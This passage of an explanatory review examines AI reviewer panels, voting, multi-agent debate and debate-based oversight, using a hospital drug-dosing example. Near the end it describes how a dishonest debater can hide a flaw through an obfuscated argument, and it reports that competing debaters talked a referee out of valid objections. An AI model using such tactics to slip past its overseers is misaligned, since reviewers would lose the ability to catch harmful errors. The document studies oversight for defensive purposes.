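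Chen looked for questions that every model gets wrong. In a test of 67 models published in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The best prediction from the correlations between pairs of models was about half that rate. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure. But when every model is wrong, no vote among their answers, weighted or not, can pick the right one.

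The format of the question matters too. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of the questions. An approve-or-block verdict is more like multiple choice, so at least one reviewer in a large enough panel will probably object to almost any harmful dose. The hospital then has to distinguish that objection from the false ones.

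Reviewers can also share errors with the working agent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

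Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old. Still, they suggest that a hospital can't assume shared errors will disappear as its reviewers improve. A panel might miss a larger share of the assistant's remaining errors, if those are the ones that all good models make.

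### Do different models, prompts or sources help?

Using different model families usually lowers the correlation, but not by much. Kohli and Chen both measured this. So did *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to validate product labels for online shops, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which tested reasoning, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that read images:

| Source | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
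|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Even the largest relative drop, in *SynthAVE*, would only raise the worth of nine reviewers from 1.7 independent votes to 2.4. *SynthAVE* combined 21 judges, made from different models and prompts, which were together worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if it is worth few independent votes.

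Asking the same model again helps least. In *LLMs as a Jury*, repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.68. Chen compared repeated samples of the best model with a group of different models of similar accuracy, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The models needed to be similarly accurate, because two weak reviewers can outvote a good one. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote scored 10 points lower on average than the trio's best member on hard questions.

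Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, including Claude and Gemini at 0.60. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. The gain from replacing that judge with the second-stage check was largest (10.0 points) where their errors overlapped least and smallest (3.0 points) where they overlapped most. That comparison covers only six arrangements, but it supports measuring error overlap on the hospital's own cases before choosing reviewers.

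*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but these figures overstate how much the models' reasoning overlaps. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even forecasters who guess independently at around 50% will therefore have highly correlated errors.

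Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of labels or sampling more randomly does almost nothing to make judges more independent. With each of these changes, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the number to 1.94. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) raised the randomness of five open models' answers, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. They also showed models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, so shared knowledge can't be the only cause of correlation.

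Giving reviewers different sources of information may help more, but these experiments can't show by how much, because Kohli and Chen gave every model the same question and no other material. In the hospital, one reviewer could read the blood tests while another checked the pharmacy's records. If the assistant missed the kidney result because the patient summary left it out, three different models reading that summary would probably miss it too.

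### Should better reviewers get more weight?

A reviewer with a good track record should get more weight, and if the reviewers are independent, Bayes' rule gives the weights. An objection multiplies the odds that a dose is harmful by (1 − *m*)/*f*, where *m* is the reviewer's miss rate and *f* is their false-alarm rate. An approval multiplies the odds by *m*/(1 − *f*). The hospital can take the logarithms of these factors and add them up as weighted votes.

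For the imaginary reviewer, an objection multiplies the odds of harm by 16 and an approval multiplies them by 0.21. If one of three such reviewers objects and two approve, the combined factor is 16 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.7, and the chance of harm falls from the base rate of 2% to 1.4%. If the objector is a better reviewer, which misses 10% of harmful orders and falsely flags 1% of safe ones, its objection multiplies the odds by 90 and the chance of harm rises to 7.5%. If the two approving reviewers also always make the same errors, their approvals should count only once, and the chance of harm is 28% rather than the 7.5% calculated by treating them as independent.

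Such weights are hard to estimate. A hospital that has seen only 20 harmful doses can't rank its reviewers reliably, because a reviewer with a true miss rate of 20% could easily miss anywhere from one to seven of them. Even good estimates may not help much when reviewers make the same errors. Kohli weighted the nine judges by their accuracy on other labelled examples, and the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the weighted panel. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

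Without labelled cases, a system could weight each vote by the model's reported confidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried this and four other rules, and none consistently beat a single answer. One rule, called Surprisingly Popular, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. It works if a minority has the right answer and predicts that it will be outvoted. On a set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time.

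Consistency among a model's answers may be a better sign of confidence than the model's own rating. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers per question from one small model and split them into 16 groups. A group whose answers agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on 12,032 questions rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. On questions without a lopsided vote, the method corrected 366 wrong majority answers and overturned 185 right ones. The model's own ratings of whether its answers were true were slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model was usually wrong, so the gain may not carry over to a panel of strong reviewers.

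### When should a minority overrule the majority?

A dissenting reviewer is sometimes right, but always following the dissenter would do far more harm than good. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions, discuss them for two rounds and then vote. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

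Minority Sentinel, a small statistical model trained by He and colleagues, uses the record of a discussion to estimate the chance that the minority was right. It uses 22 features, such as whether the dissenter held its position, whether it brought new arguments and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of these features by rating the quality of the arguments. The system overruled the majority only when the estimated chance exceeded a threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each of six sets of questions.

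Minority Sentinel overruled the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly nine times, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o judged the same discussions directly, it overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He et al. attribute this drop to blind spots that GPT-4o shared with the three models. But GPT-4o may also have overruled the majority too readily, and it had no threshold tuned to prevent this.

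The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same predictions they used to measure the gain, and one set of questions had only 33 split votes. With a single threshold for all six sets, the best gain was 1.08 points. The method also needs labelled disagreements from the same kind of task, which a new hospital system wouldn't have. And it can't help when none of the three final votes is correct, which happened on about 16% of the questions.

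He et al. treated the harm of a wrong overruling as equal to the benefit of a right one. That suits a quiz, but in the hospital, overruling two approvals delays a dose, while overruling two objections could release a harmful one. A hospital could reasonably let a lone objector stop an order on fairly weak evidence, but never let a lone approver release one.

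## Does debate beat independent votes?

When AI reviewers disagree, a hospital can count their votes or have them debate first. Debate takes more computation, because each reviewer has to read the others' answers and write a new one. It also makes the final verdicts depend on one another, so agreement among the reviewers is weaker evidence that they are right. Debate is worthwhile only if it corrects more errors than it spreads.

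### The 2023 protocol

Du and colleagues introduced a procedure in which copies of one model answer separately, then all revise at the same time. Before revising, each copy receives the others' full answers and a request to use them as additional information.

In one example, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answers 225 and the second gives the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds, and gets 560. After one more round, it also answers 595.

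Du and colleagues tested debate among three copies of an early ChatGPT model. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote of three and 67.0% for a single agent. On primary-school maths, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, each give or take almost four points. Most of the tests had only 100 questions. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do. The agents tended to give way easily, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

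### What would a fair comparison look like?

These results don't show that the discussion itself helped. The vote used three answers per question, whereas three agents debating over two rounds write at least six. Each revision also gives an agent another chance to check its own work, with or without advice from the others. A fair test gives the method without debate the same computation, either as extra votes or as extra rounds in which each agent reconsiders alone.

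In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) weighed the accuracy of several debate systems against their cost and time. Debate did not reliably beat sampling several answers from a model and taking the most common one. But its results depended heavily on the settings, and several systems improved with tuning. Adjusting how readily the agents agreed could make debate more accurate than every other method tested. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to do this tuning.

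Later tests with matched budgets have found small differences at most. Huang and colleagues, who showed that models often make their own answers worse when they review them, also found that debate did no better than a vote over the same number of responses. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reviews two more comparisons. In one, a single call to a model matched or beat five multi-agent designs under an equal limit on reasoning, except when the source material was heavily corrupted. In the other, debate finished 1.3 points ahead of voting, which was within the margin of error. There, a model with 8 billion parameters scored lower in every arrangement than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

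### Why discussion may leave the average unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took one vote before the agents had talked and another after. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, with these average scores:

| Model | One agent | Vote of five, no debate | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
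| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The first vote needed five answers per question, and the two-round debate needed 15. For Qwen, though, the whole gap comes from one test, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and debate averages 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead.

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of belief. Each agent starts with some units of belief in each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of its units. After reading the group's answers, including its own, it adds one unit for each answer it has read. Suppose it starts with *A* units, of which a share *p* is on the right answer, and then reads *n* answers, of which *c* are right. Its new share is

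(*Ap* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*).

If the agents in the group are also right with probability *p* on average, the expected value of *c* is *np*, so the expected new share is

(*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

For example, suppose an agent with six of its ten units on the right dose reads five answers. On average, three of them will be right, giving it nine units out of 15, which is still 60%. If four are right, its belief in the right dose rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. The belief can move in either direction by chance, but on average it stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

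This result is about the average agent, and the accuracy of the group's decision can change differently. Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, so that their majority is right 68% of the time. If debate led them all to copy the same randomly chosen member, each agent would still be right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy would fall to 60%. If debate led them all to copy the majority, each agent's accuracy would rise to 68%, but the group's decision would be no more accurate than its first vote.

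The argument assumes that agents treat each message as one vote, regardless of how good its reasoning is. If sound arguments persuade agents more often than unsound ones, beliefs drift towards the truth and debate helps. The argument also assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. A weak agent among strong ones should gain from listening, although Choi and colleagues extend the theory to mixed groups and show that a measure of the whole group's belief still stays constant on average. All the agents in their experiments had the same material. In the hospital, a reviewer that has read the blood test can give the others information they could not get by counting answers.

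Individual agents' measured accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. The researchers then tried to push the agents' beliefs towards the right answer. When they stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's average reached about 83% after five rounds, but this method requires an answer key. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority answer instead of a key. They averaged 74% to 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% that Qwen had scored by voting before any debate.

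### Three small models and a control without peers

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the effect of reading other agents' answers from that of thinking for longer. They used 2,400 questions, divided equally between knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, and 1,700 of them had a reference answer. Each group was three copies of one small open model: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. In the debates, each copy answered alone, then read the other two copies' answers and revised its own over three rounds. In the control, which the researchers call reflection, each copy had the same number of rounds but saw only its own earlier answers.

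The main results cover non-numeric questions with a reference answer, and leave out questions on which any agent gave an unreadable answer:

| Difference in percentage points | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The paper calls the vote "equal-compute", but its method shows that the vote used only the three first answers, while a debate used 12. Debate therefore used four times as many answers to gain about one point over the vote. Reflection also used 12 answers, and debate's accuracy gains over it were inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. The gain was larger for Llama, mainly because Llama did worse when it reflected alone.

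The rise in unanimous errors matters to anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of safety. When a group split two to one at first and later agreed, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. This was also the most common way for a group to become unanimously wrong.

Longer debates removed almost all independence. Batra and colleagues ran 12 rounds on a subset of 600 questions. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. On such questions, by the previous section's measure, three debating agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three reflecting agents as 1.70 to 2.10. If the three reviewers in the hospital example lost this much independence, blocking a dose whenever any of them objected would miss close to 20% of harmful doses, compared with 0.8% if they were independent.

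Many agents also changed their answers before writing any reasoning. The researchers interrupted agents right after they read their peers' responses and made them answer immediately. Of the Qwen agents that would go on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The explanation an agent writes after changing its answer may therefore justify a choice it has already made, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as a record of why the answer changed.

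Still, the agents did more than count answers. Seeing a peer's reasoning without the answer influenced Qwen about twice as much as seeing the answer alone. This breaks one of the assumptions in Choi and colleagues' model, but being swayed by reasoning helps only if good reasoning is more persuasive than bad, and the small gains in accuracy suggest that the difference was slight. All three models also gave more weight to a peer described as having a good track record than to one introduced as a professor, so a description in the prompt can sway a verdict even when the argument stays the same.

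Batra and colleagues tested three small models. Each group contained copies of a single model, and they used only one protocol, in which each copy read the output of all the others. They don't claim that the effects would be the same size in other settings. Larger models might be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and a group of different models might gain more from reading one another's output.

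### Does a hostile debate change anyone's mind?

A transcript full of disagreement can give a false impression of scrutiny. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, and told members at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models were newer than Batra and colleagues' and included three versions of GPT-5.6. Under friendly instructions, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. Yet the members' last choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

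These agents hardly changed their positions, while the agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* were quick to agree. The difference may come from the models or the questions. Batra and colleagues' consensus figures also cover only groups that started out divided. Opinion questions have no right answer, so Qian's results can't show whether the members should have changed their minds. But they suggest that a reviewer instructed to be hostile will express disagreement whether or not it has found a fault. The hospital should therefore ignore the reviewer's tone and look for a specific objection, such as the kidney result.

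### Evidence in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested debate among seven copies of a model, which judged answers on six test sets and discussed their verdicts for up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher than a majority vote of seven in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because some of the losses were large. On one reasoning test, Llama 3.1 scored 81.8% with the majority vote and 74.0% with debate.

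Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on most of the tests, gained on all six, by 2.1 points on average. Its largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8%. Stronger models may make better use of discussion, but one model isn't enough to establish that, and the vote again used less computation than the debate.

Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats an initial vote. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but the two proofs start from different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent begins with the right understanding of the task, and that each answer gives the others separate evidence about it. They acknowledge that this may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. The results from *Who Convinced Whom?* suggest that it often fails, at least for copies of small models.

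Their method for ending debates early has a more limited use. After each round, it estimates the distribution of the judges' accuracy across a set of cases and compares it with the previous round's. It ends the debates when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten rounds. But the method counts how many judges are correct, so it needs an answer key. A hospital could use it on past orders to choose a number of rounds, but couldn't use it to decide when to end a debate about a new order.

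In Chen and colleagues' cooperative debates, two debaters fill gaps in each other's arguments, quote evidence that a program matches against the source, and name a way their own claim could be wrong. A referee then decides whether the answer under review contains an error. The researchers measured performance with F2, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right and gives more weight to the first. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 each scored about 82 out of 100 alone. With GPT-4o mini as the referee, they averaged 86.3 when they cooperated and 57.3 when they competed.

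Cooperation clearly beat competition here, but high scores are easy to get on this test. It uses the same Kamoi and colleagues benchmark of GPT-4 answers, about 62% of which contain errors. A reviewer that flagged every answer would score about 89. On the task of writing maths problems, the published scores imply that the cooperating pair caught every error but also flagged about 90% of the sound answers. At that rate, the hospital would get about 880 false alarms from its 980 safe doses. The experiment is good evidence that competing debaters can persuade a referee to drop valid objections, but weak evidence that cooperating debaters make a good reviewer.

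### More roles, more votes or a larger model?

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares three ways of using extra computation on 300 factual claims. Every system read the same passages and could not search for more. One system, the "Tribunal", has several roles that never answer one another, so it is closer to a division of labour than to a debate. An advocate and a challenger each present findings supported by quotations. A program checks that the quotations exist, and an auditor judges what each one shows without seeing who proposed it or for which side. A program then works out the verdict or abstains.

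| System | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge (9B) | 186 | 3,754 |
| Larger judge (27B) | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five readings by the small judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 17,244 |
| Small judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

The vote and the combined system each scored about three points higher than the small judge but used five to six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The larger judge did worse mainly because it more often answered that the evidence was insufficient. When it reached a decision, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the small judge. The researchers had developed the prompt with the small model, so a different prompt might close the gap.

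The Tribunal on its own lost accuracy mostly because it abstained on 132 claims. A hospital might accept that, since it could send those cases to a pharmacist. But the Tribunal also overturned seven correct verdicts when it was allowed to overrule the small judge, and its checks could still all fail on the same claim. In a test with the relevant evidence removed, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted this passage as a refutation, the program confirmed the quotation was real, and the auditor accepted it.

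The auditor's model largely determined the result. Two versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor reached the same result on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. A larger auditor model was no more reliable, so the hospital should choose its auditor by testing candidates on its own cases.

### Choosing when and how to debate

Most of this evidence concerns one debate design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and the group votes at the end. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. Other designs may work better, but the existing results can already inform several choices.

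Reviewers should record a verdict before they read anyone else's. Most debates already start this way, so this adds no work, and it preserves early objections that reviewers tend to drop during discussion. The hospital could hold an order after any initial objection and release it only if the debate produced a reason that someone could check, such as a newer blood test.

The evidence for mixing models in a debate is thin. In a test by Du and colleagues on 20 maths problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17 after debating. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different personas, such as doctor and programmer, which changes how the model approaches a question but doesn't give it new knowledge. On medical exam questions, the personas scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote. On maths, a similar mix of personas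 scored 80.3% with debate and 93.7% with a vote.

An agent told to disagree may stop a group from settling on an answer too early, but it may also invent objections, as Chen and colleagues' competing debaters did. It would be safer to have the agent search for specific evidence. For example, the hospital could ask one agent to look for any test result that rules out the dose, and allow it to report that it found none.

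In Choi and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy was highest after two or fewer rounds of debate. Du and colleagues saw arithmetic performance improve for longer, but it changed little after the fourth round. Two rounds would be a sensible starting point for the hospital's own tests.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared debate with single answers and voting on medical exam questions. A single answer used 653 tokens on average and was right 76.6% of the time. Debate used 4,034 tokens and was right 81.9% of the time, because it changed 11.9% of the answers from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong. A vote among five answers used 3,482 tokens and was right 77.3% of the time. Debate also beat the vote on the five other test sets.

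That is some of the best evidence for debate when both methods use similar amounts of compute, but the vote may have been at a disadvantage. By default, the experiments used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the vote used it too, counting its five answers would have been little better than taking one.

The iMAD system starts a debate only when one seems likely to help. An agent answers the question, argues against its own answer and rates its confidence in both sides. A small classifier then computes a score from 41 features of the question and the response, including words that express hesitation. If the score falls below a threshold, the system starts a debate. It debated 13.5% of the medical questions. The debates corrected 7.1% of all answers and made 1.7% wrong that had been right, so accuracy rose to 82.0%. The system used 1,300 tokens per question.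 At that rate, reviewing the hospital's 1,000 orders would take 1.3 million tokens, compared with 4.0 million for debating every order.

A rival system that used only the model's confidence to decide when to debate reached 79.2%. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence, which makes confidence a poor trigger. Their own classifier is better, but it skipped debates that would have corrected another 4.8% of the answers, and it is most likely to miss errors that the agent states fluently and without hesitation. The order that ignores the kidney result could easily be one of those errors. So the hospital should also start some debates by rule, such as when a patient with failing kidneys is due to receive a drug that the kidneys clear.

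## Can a referee judge agents that know more than it does?

When agents still disagree after a debate, a referee may have to choose between them with less information or expertise than they have. A long patient record might not fit in its context window, or it might be weaker at pharmacology than the assistant it is checking. It then can't work out the right dose itself and compare it with the agents' answers, so it has to judge by what the agents show it.

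### Three ways to reach a verdict

A referee can score a single output against written criteria. The hospital might have the referee rate each order from 1 to 5 for how well it suits the patient's kidney function, weight and allergies, and block any order that scores below 3. A referee can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. Comparison needs no fixed scale, but the hospital usually has only one order to check, and the better of two doses may still do harm. Finally, a referee can read arguments before it decides, either from one agent that recommends an answer or from two that defend opposite answers.

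AI judges find it hard to compare answers. Hu and colleagues tested single judges on two sets of paired answers, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 76.7% on one set and 63.7% on the other. Three smaller models scored between 55.6% and 58.3% on the harder set. These models are now old, but newer ones also struggle when the better answer is a matter of judgement.

### Biases and their remedies

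A verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which of two candidates the referee reads first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested 19 models on choosing between pairs of research proposals on AI safety. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points.

The usual remedy is to ask the referee twice, once in each order, and average the answers. If it gives dose A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 50%, and the hospital should treat the case as a tie and escalate it. Averaging removes the bias from the order but doesn't make a poor judge good. When Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, the models whose answers had changed most with the order still tended to score worst.

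A test of referees can have a similar flaw. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when it paired good and bad designs, books and other items, the good item was on the same side in about 92% of pairs. A judge that always chose that side would have looked excellent. Randomising the sides brought the figure to about 50%.

The length of an argument can also sway a referee. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found strong biases in model judges, including one related to length, and limited each debater to 150 words per turn. A word limit is simple to enforce, but it could force a debater to leave out a relevant test result if a patient's history is complicated.

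Referees may also favour writing like their own, since Goel and colleagues' judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One remedy, which Qian used when rating replies in committee debates, is to take the referee from a different model family and hide which model wrote each reply. This probably helps only in part, since a model's style can reveal its origin and models from different companies can still be alike. Baig and colleagues avoided the problem by having one model, Claude Opus 4.6, write all the proposals, so a preference for its style gave neither side an obvious advantage.

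In the *TASTE* experiments, models also showed a bias towards proposals that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to focus on how well a proposal fitted the question that prompted it. That fit drove 42% of their justifications when both proposals came from the same question, compared with 5% when they came from different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. The hospital could likewise leave out material the referee is supposed to ignore, rather than rely on an instruction to ignore it.

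### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Removing these biases doesn't give a referee knowledge it lacks. Debate is meant to make up for the missing knowledge, because an opponent can keep questioning the weakest part of a false answer until the dispute reaches something the referee can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One agent writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first agent traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

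### Khan and colleagues' hidden stories

Khan and colleagues tested this idea with questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only the question, the answers and three rounds of argument. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

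The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Half the time, the model had to defend the wrong answer.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The model judge did little better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones than a judge who believed every consultant, who would have scored 50%. Adding a second debater helped both human and model judges. The human judges also gave more accurate confidence ratings after a debate than after a consultancy, which matters if a hospital wants its referee to escalate doubtful cases.

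The human result is more impressive. The 21 judges who completed the selection process were nearly as accurate as people in an earlier study who had read the text and scored 89%, although Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better than that on their questions. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, far above the 76% it scored with debate. The hospital's referee should therefore read the record if it can, and rely on debate only when it can't.

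Experiments with human debaters have had mixed results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes early experiments in which one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A 2023 study had better results with strong human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors people made with a single consultant in that study arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can point to what the consultant left out.

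### When the judge lacks skill instead of information

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study mainly lacked information. A referee may also have the whole record but not understand it. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a source article. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a small Gemma model to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

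Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the judge couldn't see the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none, and only if the judge was reasonably capable. More turns, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference.

These results suggest that debate helps more when the referee lacks facts than when it lacks skill. In the hospital, a debater can quote a kidney result from a record that the referee hasn't read, and the referee can use it. But if the dispute is about how two drugs interact, the referee may understand the second argument no better than the first. Kenton and colleagues remained hopeful, partly because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. A referee trained to judge debates might do better, and so might debaters trained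 on its verdicts.

The comparison with consultancy also overstates debate's advantage, because the consultant is told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A hospital's assistant recommends the dose it considers best. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer, and the judge was as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right.

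A referee like that approves harmful doses as readily as safe ones, so its approval doesn't make harm any less likely. When the researchers added an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the agent's wrong choices but accepted slightly fewer of its right ones. That tradeoff would usually be worth making for dangerous drugs.

An opponent can also make a referee's judgment worse. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, competing debaters persuaded a referee to drop valid objections. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth may disclose information that nobody wanted in the transcript. For example, an agent might quote a patient's psychiatric notes to win an argument about a dose, so the hospital would need to limit what debaters can cite.

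### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on the opponent being able to find the false step. A dishonest agent can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, one that everyone knows contains a flaw but in which no one can feasibly locate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged without special effort in earlier experiments.

Their example uses prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is two large primes multiplied together. She and her opponent, Bob, both know from a quick test that she is wrong. But the test doesn't reveal the two primes, and finding them is so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on the difficulty.

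Alice now divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he challenges a range, she divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Bob will almost certainly end up at a range with no factor in it, where Alice's claim is true. The judge checks that claim and rules for Alice.

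The agents could instead write out every step of their argument in a form that a person can check. That makes hidden flaws easier to expose, but the judge and the debaters can no longer skip most of the argument, which is the main way debate saves work.

### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to choose a claim on which she thinks his estimate is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. Leaving out a weight that changes from round to round, her reward is

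direction × (answer − Bob's probability),

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 if she has no objection. The answer is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In the last round, it comes from human judgement. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's estimates for the next set of smaller claims, so he loses points if his estimates don't fit together.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor, and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing:

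0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob can also give a probability near zero to her original claim that the number is prime, which denies her the reward for a convincing answer. He no longer has to know where the flaw is. But if the number were prime, an honest Alice would know that all ten claims were true and would gain 0.1 whichever one she picked.

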